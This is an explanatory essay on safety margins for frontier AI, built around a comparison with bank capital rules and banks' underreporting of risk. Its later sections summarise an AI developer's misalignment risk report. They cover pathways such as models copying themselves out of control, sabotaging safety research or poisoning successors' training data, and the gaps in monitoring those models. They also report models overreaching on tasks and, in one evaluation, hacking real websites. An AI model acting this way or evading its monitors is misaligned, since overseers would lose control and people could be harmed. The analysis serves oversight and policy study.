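# Safety margins for frontier AI that do not depend on the developer's own risk estimates: what bank capital rules suggest

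## What is a safety margin that does not rest on the developer's own risk estimate?

A safety margin is the distance between what a rule permits and the point where people expect harm. It exists because the estimate of that point may be wrong. In both banking and advanced AI development, the firm that profits from taking a risk also supplies the estimate that determines how much risk it may take. A large bank can use its own statistics about its borrowers to calculate how much of its owners' money the rules require it to put at risk. Similarly, a company that trains a powerful AI model writes the assessment it then uses to decide whether to release the model.

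A developer's risk estimate can go wrong even if nobody is dishonest, because estimating the risk of a rare disaster takes many judgement calls, and people whose pay depends on the answer will tend to settle the close ones in the same direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts at least the general point, writing that a race to the bottom under commercial incentives can make the risks of AI more acute (Amodei 2026). But a firm usually knows more about its risks than anyone outside it. Bank regulators have dealt with both facts for decades. They let large banks use their own risk models, meaning any method of estimating their risk, whether statistical or argued, and after the financial crisis of 2007–2008 they added limits that those models cannot lower. AI has few such limits so far.

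### Bank capital in one small example

A bank with 100 of assets, nearly all of them loans, might be funded with 95 from depositors and other lenders and 5 from its owners. The owners' 5 is the bank's capital, the part of its funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Capital equals what the bank owns minus what it owes. The bank has lent this money out along with the rest, so "holding" capital, as people often put it, does not mean keeping cash in a vault.

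Now suppose borrowers fail to repay 5 of the 100. Assets fall to 95, debts stay at 95, and the capital is gone. The depositors can in principle still get everything back, but they would bear the loss from the next bad loan, and any who suspect this have good reason to withdraw their money before the others do. In *Bank regulation and supervision*, a lecture by staff of the Basel committee that sets the international standards, Esho, Farag and Reynolds (2025) stress that the owners' loss is automatic. Common shares bear it the moment an asset loses value, without any decision by the bank's managers or its supervisor.

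One bank capital rule, the leverage ratio, requires capital equal to at least a flat share of all assets. A bank therefore needs as much capital for a mortgage on a solid house as for an unsecured loan of the same size to a struggling firm. To account for such differences in risk, the main requirement uses risk-weighted assets. The bank multiplies each asset by a percentage that reflects its assumed risk, adds up the results, and divides its capital by the total to get its capital ratio. Ordinary accounting provisions should cover the losses the bank expects in a normal year, so the capital is for unexpected losses.

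The standards set minimum capital at 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets and add buffers, the basic one being 2.5 per cent. A bank must always stay above the minimum, but in a bad year it may run down the buffer and keep lending. It must then restrict dividends and bonuses until it has rebuilt the buffer.

A great deal then depends on who picks the weights. Under the standardised approach the regulator does. Under the alternative, the internal ratings-based approach, a bank with its supervisor's approval estimates for itself how likely its borrowers are to default and, in the advanced version, how much it would lose if they did. Here are both approaches applied to the small bank, with invented weights:

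| | Amount | Regulator's weight | Risk-weighted | Bank's own weight | Risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 60 | 30% | 18 | 10% | 6 |
| Business loans | 40 | 100% | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 58 | | 46 |
| Capital ratio (capital of 5) | | | 8.6% | | 10.9% |

Under the regulator's weights, the bank meets the minimum but has used most of its buffer. If it uses its own weight for mortgages, it meets both the minimum and the full buffer, which together come to 10.5 per cent. Its loans and capital are the same in either case, and a loss of 5 would still wipe out the owners. To meet both requirements, the bank needs capital of 6.1 under the regulator's weights and 4.8 under its own mortgage weight.

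The lower figure may be right. Arnal and Lannoo (2026), in *Do Not Blame Basel*, defend a limit on banks' own risk models but also give the case for having them: a sophisticated bank may measure risk more precisely than a rulebook can, a safe mortgage book deserves a lower requirement, and building the estimates gives banks a reason to understand what they own. But an outsider who sees only the ratio of 10.9 per cent cannot tell whether the bank's mortgages are safe or its estimate of their risk is too low.

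### Who decides on the release of an AI model

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Many have published a safety framework, a policy on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve name capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger protection, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Nine give conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development.

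To find out whether an AI model has reached a threshold, the developer runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do. The results feed into a risk report, a written assessment of how likely the developer's AI models are to contribute to catastrophic harm. Such a report can look more like a legal brief than a bank's default statistics. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misalignment (AI models acting on aims their developer did not intend) on eight numbered claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that it is very unlikely that any model has severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour and is still unknown to the company. Because the risk model here is an argument, a reader who doubts one of the claims has to judge how much of the conclusion depends on it.

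The developer then makes the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment that follows. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, learn of the decision afterwards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force since July 2026 requires their approval beforehand only where the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' AI models pose anyway.

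Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report if the trust asks for it. Review is also compulsory if the report covers an AI model that the company itself judges able to speed up AI research dramatically and leaves out so much that the public could not assess the conclusion. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but the policy gives them no power to stop a release.

So far, the law has mostly turned developers' promises into duties. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but the thresholds in it are still the ones the developer uses. The European Union's Code of Practice asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI (2026) explained its compliance with both by applying parts of its own Preparedness Framework.

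### Three degrees of independence

An independent margin is a safety margin whose size depends on observable facts or an outside body's decision, so the firm's own risk estimate cannot shrink it. Real arrangements meet this definition to different degrees.

**The developer chooses the margin.** Anthropic's original policy contained a sixfold buffer, measured in training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Its tests were supposed to give warning while an AI model was still that far below the dangerous level. Anthropic (2026) records in the policy's version history that a review a year later found the company had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict the distance with confidence. The company judged the risk minimal and amended the policy to note the problem. That judgement may well have been correct, but the same company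 set the margin, failed to establish it, assessed the resulting risk and amended the policy, so the margin is not independent under the strict definition.

A developer can still adopt margins of this kind sincerely and at real expense. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next AI model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier AI models until it had better filters against misuse. Anthropic's management imposed these delays and can also lift them.

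**An outsider chooses the margin, and the developer supplies the inputs.** When a bank uses its own ratings, the regulator sets the 8 per cent capital ratio and the bank estimates how likely its borrowers are to default. The AI counterpart would be an official ceiling on estimated risk. Aviation in the United States has such a ceiling, under which the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, think ceilings of this type are more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to the harm. They still advise developers to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable and a ceiling may reward a developer for producing artificially low ones.

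**Outsiders can check both the rule and the inputs.** Anyone with a bank's audited accounts can approximately recompute its leverage ratio, and a supervisor can redo the standardised weights without relying on the bank's view of its borrowers. The closest equivalent in AI is the compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on providers of general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But Koessler and colleagues call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter. Two AI models trained with equal compute may differ in danger as much as two loan books of equal size.

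Independence in this sense is separate from enforcement. Amodei has compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to the work of bank regulators. Karpf (2026), a critic of the company, replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have an effect only because the government backs them with serious penalties. This seems right, and it applies equally to the crudest and most easily checked limit. Amodei has since moved some way towards this view. Johnson reports him suggesting that new legislation could let a federal centre decide when a pause in training is warranted. If that centre had to work from the developers' own risk reports, its decisions would still depend on information the developers supplied.

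### Absorbing a loss and preventing one

Bank capital settles in advance who pays when a borrower defaults, but it does not prevent the default. The arrangement works because the loss is a sum of money, it cannot exceed the bank's assets, and the owners have agreed to bear it. A weight limit on a bridge, by contrast, is meant to prevent failure. Engineers set it below the load at which they expect the bridge to fail, and it offers no protection once the bridge has collapsed.

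Most of the harms in safety frameworks are like a bridge collapse. If an AI model helps someone make a pathogen, no reserve the developer could have set aside would absorb the loss in the victims' place. A capital requirement therefore cannot be applied directly to AI. Regulators' methods for setting the size of a margin and protecting it from the estimates of the firm it binds might still carry over.

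The two kinds of margin overlap somewhat. Under a minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent, a bank with capital of 5 cannot grow beyond about 167 of assets, so capital also limits load to some extent, and owners with more to lose have reason to lend more carefully. A clearer difference is that shareholders' capital absorbs a loss without anyone having to decide anything, whereas a limit on deployment does nothing until somebody holds the AI model back. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold models back.

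Safety margins could be applied to AI in three places. The first is a *deployment threshold*, a condition that, once met, bars a release or requires further safeguards before it. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its AI model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* therefore called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI both wrote the threshold and decided that Astra had met it. In an independent version, someone else would do at least one of those tasks.

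A *compute reserve* is computing capacity that a developer keeps free, or can free at once, for safety work and emergencies. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its AI models adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. A developer with a reserve could start such monitoring the same day, while one using all its chips for training and paying customers would first have to cut back on one or the other.

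*Fallback capacity* is the ability of a developer's customers and of society to keep essential work going when an AI model is withdrawn. A hospital that drafts its discharge letters with a model has this capacity if its doctors can still write the letters themselves, or if another supplier's model can take over the same day. Of the three, this is the closest to bank capital, because it absorbs the disruption caused by a withdrawal. It also helps prevent harm, since a regulator will hesitate to order a model offline if hospitals cannot work without it.

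## Why did bank regulators stop trusting banks' own risk models?

When regulators first accepted banks' risk models, in 1996, they required capital of at least three times the loss that a bank's model estimated, mainly to guard against imprecision. Studies after the financial crisis found that many estimates were too low, and that the shortfall was largest where a low estimate saved the bank the most capital. Multiplying the estimates does little to fix this problem.

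### Fixed weights, then an exception for trading

The first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I of 1988, did not let banks use their own risk estimates. It sorted assets into groups with risk weights of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100 per cent, and an ordinary company loan was weighted at 100 per cent regardless of the borrower. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, liken this to a flat tax that penalises banks for holding safe assets.

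Regulators first let banks use their own risk models to set capital for trading. In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standardised charge for the risk that market prices move against a bank, and the industry asked to use its in-house models instead. The committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) sets out the terms on which it agreed. Each day the bank calculates its value-at-risk, the loss that its trading positions should have only a 1 per cent chance of exceeding over ten trading days of price changes. Its capital charge is the higher of the previous day's figure and three times the average over the past sixty business days.

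Many banks thought a multiplier of three was too high, and some argued that their risk models were precise enough to need none. The committee replied with a list of weaknesses that would apply equally to a bank with no stake in the result. Extreme price moves are more common than the usual statistical assumptions imply, volatility can change abruptly, and end-of-day positions leave out the risks a bank takes during the day. Risk models also simplify how complex instruments gain and lose value, and they cannot capture truly exceptional events.

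The Basle Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) requires banks to compare their risk estimates with what then happened. A bank counts the days in the past year, about 250 of them, on which it lost more than its one-day value-at-risk. An accurate risk model should produce two or three of these exceptions. A bank with up to four is in the green zone, and its multiplier stays at three. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier normally rises by 0.40 to 0.85 unless the bank can show that its risk model is sound. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier rises to four almost automatically and the bank must start improving its risk model at once.

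The committee admitted that this test was weak. By its figures, an accurate risk model has about an 11 per cent chance of leaving the green zone in a given year through bad luck. If losses exceed the estimate twice as often as they should, the risk model still has a 44 per cent chance of staying in the green zone.

The penalties are also modest compared with what a bank could gain. If a bank reports half its true value-at-risk and is given the highest multiplier, four, its capital requirement is twice its true value-at-risk. An honest bank's requirement is three times. On the formula alone, a bank that understates its risk by more than a quarter needs less capital than an honest bank, even with the full penalty. The stronger deterrent is the supervisor's power to forbid the bank from using its risk model for capital purposes, but this depends on the supervisor being willing to use it.

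The multiplier is not an independent margin, because the bank supplies the figure that regulators multiply. The committee's *Press Release on Market Risk* of December 1996 reports estimates on real portfolios in which banks' own risk models generally gave a lower capital charge than the standardised method. The committee welcomed this as fair credit for diversification and as a reason for banks to build good risk models.

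### The Basel II formula for a mortgage

Loans account for far more of a typical bank's capital requirement than trading does. Basel II, which the committee published in 2004 and Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own estimates for loans too, in the hope that requirements would follow risk more closely. German supervisors approved risk models one loan portfolio at a time, and a bank first had to prove that it had used the model in its credit decisions for at least three years.

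The committee deliberately set capital requirements lower under the new approach than under the standardised one, because banks would otherwise have had little reason to pay for it. Since regulators intended some of the reduction, a lower requirement at a bank using the new approach does not prove manipulation. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied applied to use it, but these held about half the loans.

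The bank does not choose the formula, only what goes into it. For a mortgage, three inputs come from the bank:

- PD, the probability that the borrower defaults within a year
- LGD, or loss given default, the share of the loan that the bank would then lose
- the amount that the borrower would owe at that point

As the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets it out, the capital requirement K for a mortgage, as a share of the loan, is:

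K = LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD ]

N is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a point on the bell curve into the probability of landing below it. G does the reverse. In the formula, a borrower defaults when the value of their assets falls below a threshold, and G(PD) is the threshold that matches the bank's estimate. The asset value depends partly on the borrower's own luck and partly on the economy, which all borrowers share. R, the correlation, determines how much the economy matters, and the committee fixed it at 0.15 for mortgages. G(0.999) represents an economy so bad that a worse one should come only once in a thousand years.

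The whole N term is then the share of borrowers who would default in such a year. The formula subtracts PD because capital is only for unexpected losses. K is above zero only because defaults come in clusters. If R were zero, a large bank's default rate would equal PD every year, and K would be zero.

To get the risk weight, the bank multiplies K by 12.5, the inverse of the 8 per cent minimum. Here are the results for a mortgage of €200,000 with a loss given default of 25 per cent, at two estimates of the default probability:

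| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the once-in-a-thousand-years case | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Loss in that case, as a share of the loan | 2.76% | 1.68% |
| Less the expected loss | 0.25% | 0.13% |
| Capital requirement K | 2.51% | 1.56% |
| Risk weight | 31.3% | 19.5% |
| Capital needed | about €5,010 | about €3,120 |

Halving the estimate reduces the required capital by 38 per cent. The Basel II annex *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) lists the same two risk weights.

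A bank could easily get PD wrong by this much. If a large book of mortgages has a true default probability of 1 per cent, then under the formula's assumptions the default rate will be 0.5 per cent or lower in about 45 years out of 100, because a few terrible years pull up the average. A bank whose records cover only a few good years could work carefully and honestly and still estimate 0.5 per cent.

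The committee chose the 99.9 per cent level partly to protect against errors in banks' estimates. This protection has the same weakness as the multiplier of three, because a bank that lowers its PD estimate reduces both the requirement and the cushion within it. The correlation also depended partly on the banks, since the committee derived it from historical losses and from capital figures that large banks had calculated for themselves. No one can back-test a loss that should occur once in a thousand years. A supervisor can compare a bank's PD estimate with its actual defaults, but that gives one result a year, compared with 250 for a trading desk.

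### Thirty-two banks rate the same borrowers

Supervisors can check banks' risk estimates by comparing what different banks estimate for the same borrowers. For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), supervisors gave 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions a list of real borrowers, made up of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. The committee called the list a hypothetical portfolio, but each bank gave estimates only for borrowers it was actually exposed to. Supervisors mostly asked about a standard unsecured loan, regardless of what the bank had actually lent. Using the same borrowers and type of loan removed most of the real differences in risk that could explain why one bank's estimates were lower than another's.

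The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk, but agreed much less on how risky each borrower was. If every bank started with a capital ratio of 10 per cent and replaced its own risk weights with the median ones, the ratio would change by less than one percentage point at 22 of the 32 banks, and by as much as two points, up or down, at the outliers. Estimates of loss given default varied most for governments, where the middle half of the banks' figures for a single country often spanned 25 to 35 percentage points.

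Supervisors visited twelve of the banks and heard some mundane explanations. Several outliers had applied data on mid-sized firms to very large ones. Many banks had seen so few defaults among borrowers of this kind that their staff had adjusted the figures by judgement. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that nine large American banks gave substantially different estimates for the same loans, though only a few were consistently high or low. That looks more like noise than deliberate manipulation. But comparing banks cannot reveal an error they all share, such as every estimate being a third too low.

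The 2013 exercise also contains the best defence of banks' risk models. Using supervisory data on about 100 banks, the committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation in average credit risk weights to differences in what the banks held, since some lend mainly to governments and others to small companies. For the 67 banks where it could calculate both old and new figures, average weights ranged from 11 to 62 per cent under Basel II, but they had already ranged from 22 to 64 per cent under Basel I, which used fixed weights instead of banks' estimates. The committee also saw some value in diverse methods, since banks that measure risk in the same way may all react to trouble in the same way.

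A 2016 follow-up found a more striking range for mortgages, which critics of banks' risk models often cite. Average risk weights ran from 5.2 to 80.2 per cent, with the middle half of banks between 14 and 31, according to *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* (2018) on the blog Money and Banking. At 5.2 per cent, a bank needs only about €420 of capital for every €100,000 it lends. The blog presents these figures as estimates for the same hypothetical portfolios, which would make them strong evidence against the models. Arnal and Lannoo treat them as averages for each bank's real mortgages, which differ between banks. Their reading seems likelier, because several banks can share a loan to a large company but rarely share a household's mortgage. If so, the range is weaker evidence against the models, since some of it may reflect differences in the mortgages themselves.

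The committee's criticism grew stronger over these years. In *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), its chairman, Stefan Ingves, said that the variation "warrants further attention". By December 2017 the committee was calling it "unacceptably wide".

### Estimates that were low where it paid

To find out whether estimates are too low, and not just inconsistent, researchers have to compare them with actual defaults or with the bank's incentives. The German reform allowed both comparisons. Supervisors approved one portfolio at a time, so the same bank had some loans for which its own estimate of the probability of default (PD) determined the capital and others for which it calculated a PD that did not yet count. Some firms had a loan of each kind, from two different banks. Both banks were then estimating the chance that the same firm would default within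 a year, but a lower estimate reduced the required capital of only one of them.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared such pairs. For the same firm in the same year, estimates that determined capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not, enough to reduce the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. The 2015 version of the paper also compared estimates with actual defaults. Loans under the new approach had an average PD of 1.8 per cent, but 2.1 to 3.0 per cent of them defaulted, depending on the year. Where the PD did not affect capital, the same group of banks' estimates were about right in the first year and slightly too high afterwards. An unexpectedly bad economy is an unlikely explanation, because it would have affected both sets of estimates. The researchers roughly calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for loans under the new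 approach by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

The gap was also widest where banks gained most from underreporting: among safe-looking borrowers, for whom a small cut in PD gives a large proportional saving, and at banks that were short of capital. Loans under the new approach also carried higher interest rates, averaging 8.9 per cent against 7.7 per cent. This suggests that the banks knew these borrowers were no safer, although the researchers had to infer the rates from firms' accounts, and a bank with little local competition can charge more for other reasons. The study does not settle whether the reform was a mistake overall, since it leaves out any benefit from the extra lending that followed.

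*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) examined 14,870 American loans that several banks had made jointly. It used estimates from fifteen banks between 2010 and 2013, and compared each bank's estimate of the probability of default with the median for the same loan. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Estimates from weakly capitalised banks could be a full percentage point below those from strongly capitalised ones, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by a third.

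The link between low capital and low risk estimates remained when the researchers followed the same bank over time, which suggests it did not arise just because more optimistic banks also hold less capital. The link was stronger for privately held borrowers, about whom outsiders know less. Weakly capitalised banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest they charged, which is odd if the estimates reflected what the banks believed. However, some banks in the sample were still in a trial period in which their estimates did not yet determine capital, though they soon would.

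Trading desks show a similar pattern. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), counted the days on which banks' losses exceeded their reported value-at-risk. Banks had substantially more of these exceptions in the quarter after their capital fell. The underreporting was worst when the financial system was under strain, when supervisors would most want to rely on the banks' numbers.

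### JPMorgan changes its risk model

In January 2012, a unit of JPMorgan's investment office that traded credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when borrowers default, exceeded its value-at-risk limit and helped push the whole bank over its own. At the end of the month, the office switched to a new risk model that cut its estimated value-at-risk by about half and put it back under the limit. The traders kept adding to their positions. They lost at least $6.2 billion, according to a 2013 report by the United States Senate's investigations subcommittee, in what became known as the "London Whale" affair, after one trader's nickname.

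JPMorgan's own task force reported in the same year that staff had been running the new risk model on spreadsheets and copying in data by hand. One formula mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. The 1996 back-testing rules had given a nearly identical error, a computer "dividing by 250 when it should be dividing by 225", as their example of a basic failure.

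The bank had set this limit itself, so it was not a capital rule, but the difficulty is the same. The error was apparently innocent, but the investment office had also pressed for quick approval of a risk model that would solve its problem with the limit, and people tend to check convenient answers less carefully. Once the new figure was in place, the office could make trades that the old one would have stopped.

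### Error, optimism and behaviour that follows the rule

These causes of failure are separate, and fixing one may do nothing about the others. The distinction matters as much for an AI developer's risk report as for a bank's capital ratio.

Honest errors come mostly from having too little data. This explains much of what the 2013 exercise found, where banks ranked borrowers similarly but had seen too few defaults to know the level of risk. There are technical remedies: banks can pool their records, supervisors can publish benchmark estimates, and everyone can add an allowance where data are thin. A general increase in capital also works, because honest estimates should err in both directions, and the extra capital covers those that are too low. Money and Banking favours this remedy over new limits on banks' risk models.

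German banks produced decent estimates for loans where the estimate did not affect their capital requirements, so more data would not have cured their optimism on other loans. A regulator has to change either who makes the estimate or the consequences of making a low one. Plosser and Santos cite a result from the economics of law enforcement that people report honestly against their own interest only if the expected punishment for not doing so is larger than what they lose by reporting. When they wrote, banks faced no specified penalty for a credit risk model that performed badly.

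Closer inspection also helps, and the European Central Bank later spent five years reviewing banks' risk models. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, conclude from a review of the research that banks have less discretion when their supervisors are more distant from them. Money and Banking suggests a check that takes less work, in which banks regularly rate hypothetical portfolios and supervisors investigate any bank whose risk estimates are always well below the rest. Because this check only compares banks with one another, it would miss optimism shared by the whole industry.

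The remaining cause is the hardest to deal with because it can arise without anyone deliberately understating an estimate. In Germany, the problem appeared in new loans, while banks did not lower the estimated probabilities of default (PDs) of existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new approach. PDs fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

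For example, a risk model that calculates the probability of default mainly from a firm's accounts might give two firms the same score. The loan officer knows that one of them is about to lose its best customer, and charges it more interest. Before the reform, the score did not affect how much capital either loan needed. Now both loans need the same small amount, so the weaker firm's loan earns a higher return on the bank's capital, and the bank makes more loans like it. The model has not changed and may have been accurate for the older loans the bank used to build it, but it is now wrong because the bank chooses loans partly by their scores.

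An inspector who examined only the design of such a risk model might find nothing to correct. The bank can re-estimate the model on the newer loans, but lending may then shift towards loans whose risk the revised model underestimates. The calculation in the German study suggests how large the combined effect can be, though it cannot separate the effect of shading from that of loan choice. A higher capital ratio would cover some of the shortfall, but it would also increase the capital a bank saves each time it reduces a risk weight. To remove that saving, a regulator needs a limit that does not depend on the bank's estimates.

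## How reliable are AI developers' estimates of their own risk?

Borrowers default every year, which gave researchers the record they needed to show that banks' estimates were too low. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so an outsider has to judge a developer's estimate mainly by the argument behind it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the best case because the company wrote its section on misalignment almost as a formula. METR, a testing organisation that has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, agrees that the risk is low but has much less confidence in the methods behind that conclusion.

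### How Anthropic arrives at a rating

The 186-page report covers the AI models that Anthropic had on 15 July 2026, a month before publication. Its misalignment section focuses on Mythos 5 and the slightly more capable Model 2. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use both models heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company has no plans to release Model 2. Including internal models makes sense because many of the harms that Anthropic worries about would begin inside the company.

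Besides misalignment, the report covers chemical and biological weapons and AI that automates research. It has no separate category for cyberattacks, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds odd. It also gives no estimate for models that Anthropic has not yet built.

Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the catastrophic harm it expects from its AI models' misaligned behaviour, excluding any harm the company would prevent. It first narrows the subject to eight pathways to catastrophe, such as an AI model copying itself out of the company's control, tampering with safety research, or poisoning the training data of its successors. Claim 7 in its argument is that this list is good enough, and Claim 8 is that there is little risk of someone deliberately making an AI model misaligned. That leaves accidental misalignment that does damage through one of the eight pathways.

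Anthropic then divides this remainder into misalignment that it has reason to think exists and misalignment that it does not know about. It splits the unknown part again, into pervasive misalignment, which would affect behaviour across a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular ones. For each part, the risk is a product:

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × harm it would do if nobody intervened × share of that harm that nobody would prevent

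Anthropic rates the factors in words:

| Misalignment | Probability | Harm without intervention | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm (Claim 4) | Low, combined with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

The formula organises the argument but can't be used to calculate anything, because nobody can multiply "very low" by "somewhat low". There is also no strict boundary between "very low" and "low", as Mowshowitz points out. By contrast, a bank's estimate of a 1 per cent default probability is precise enough to be shown wrong.

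### The evidence behind each factor

Anthropic has seen its AI models misbehave, mostly by trying too hard to complete a task, and it judges none of this misbehavior catastrophic. When it published its report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5.

Anthropic gives several reasons for thinking that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Its earlier AI models, which it trained in similar ways, showed no sign of it. When its researchers deliberately trained AI models to be misaligned, the misalignment was easy to spot. Anthropic also thinks that training is unlikely to produce bad behaviour that stays hidden until release, and its alignment assessment, a set of tests and inspections of the finished AI model, found no sign of severe problems. Its arguments about context-dependent misalignment are similar but weaker, because behaviour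 that rarely appears is easier to miss. Anthropic adds that an AI model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough.

Claim 5 is that the company would probably prevent most of the harm. The reasoning is that an AI model trying to do serious damage would probably need many attempts, many of these would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, and the company would need to catch only one of them to start responding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring has a 5 per cent chance of catching any single attempt and that a model makes sixty independent attempts. The chance that all of them escape notice is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. But if whatever hides one attempt also hides the others, the company is hardly more likely to catch any of the sixty than it would be to catch a single attempt.

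Most of the monitoring is automated. Other AI models read the logs of internal use, a second stage filters out false alarms, and Anthropic's researchers read about fifty of the remaining cases each week. Mowshowitz reports that the filter reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two of the company's tests it also discarded most of the real cases.

Nearly all of Anthropic's argument depends on Claim 1, that its AI models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. The evidence is that the models do poorly on tests of whether they can reason or act without leaving visible traces. If the tests underestimate this ability, it would be little reassurance that Anthropic has seen no severe misalignment. The company accepts that many of its other claims would then fail too.

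Anthropic's formula multiplies the probability of pervasive misalignment by the share of the harm the company would fail to prevent, and both estimates could be too low for the same reason. Suppose the probability is 1 per cent and the share is 40 per cent. The product is 0.4 per cent of the full harm. If Claim 1 is wrong, both factors rise, perhaps to 5 and 90 per cent, and the product becomes 4.5 per cent, about eleven times as much. The Basel formula for mortgages has a correlation term because borrowers tend to default at the same time. Anthropic's formula has no equivalent, although Mowshowitz makes the underlying point about Claim 6, that if pervasive misalignment exists, the company has by definition failed to detect it and so is unlikely to have done much about it.

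Mowshowitz also objects to Claim 7, arguing that Anthropic built its defences with the eight pathways in mind, so its success in addressing them is weak evidence about dangers that nobody listed. This seems the more serious criticism, because better evidence about the listed pathways would not answer it.

### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low", and in August it raised the rating to "low". By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less sure of them. One was the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which followed a series of failures at OpenAI. The hack made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment would be easy to see.

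The events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its old records. It found an evaluation in which its AI models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Claim 5 depends on somebody at the company noticing such a failure, but nobody did at the time.

Raising the rating out of general doubt is a kind of safety margin for errors in the risk model, much like the multiplier of three that regulators applied to banks' trading risk, but Anthropic chose the size of its own adjustment. Mowshowitz would have chosen a larger one and leans towards "medium". He adds that the total had to be at least "low", because Anthropic gave that rating to the risk in Claim 8 alone.

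The labels "low" and "very low" are close enough that Anthropic has mixed them up. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its technical report on Mythos 5, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. Seven weeks later, a "low" rating covered the same model.

### What METR found

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025. That month, Anthropic's Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in a pilot report that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed, partly because the models had limited capabilities. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main objection was that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the alignment assessment.

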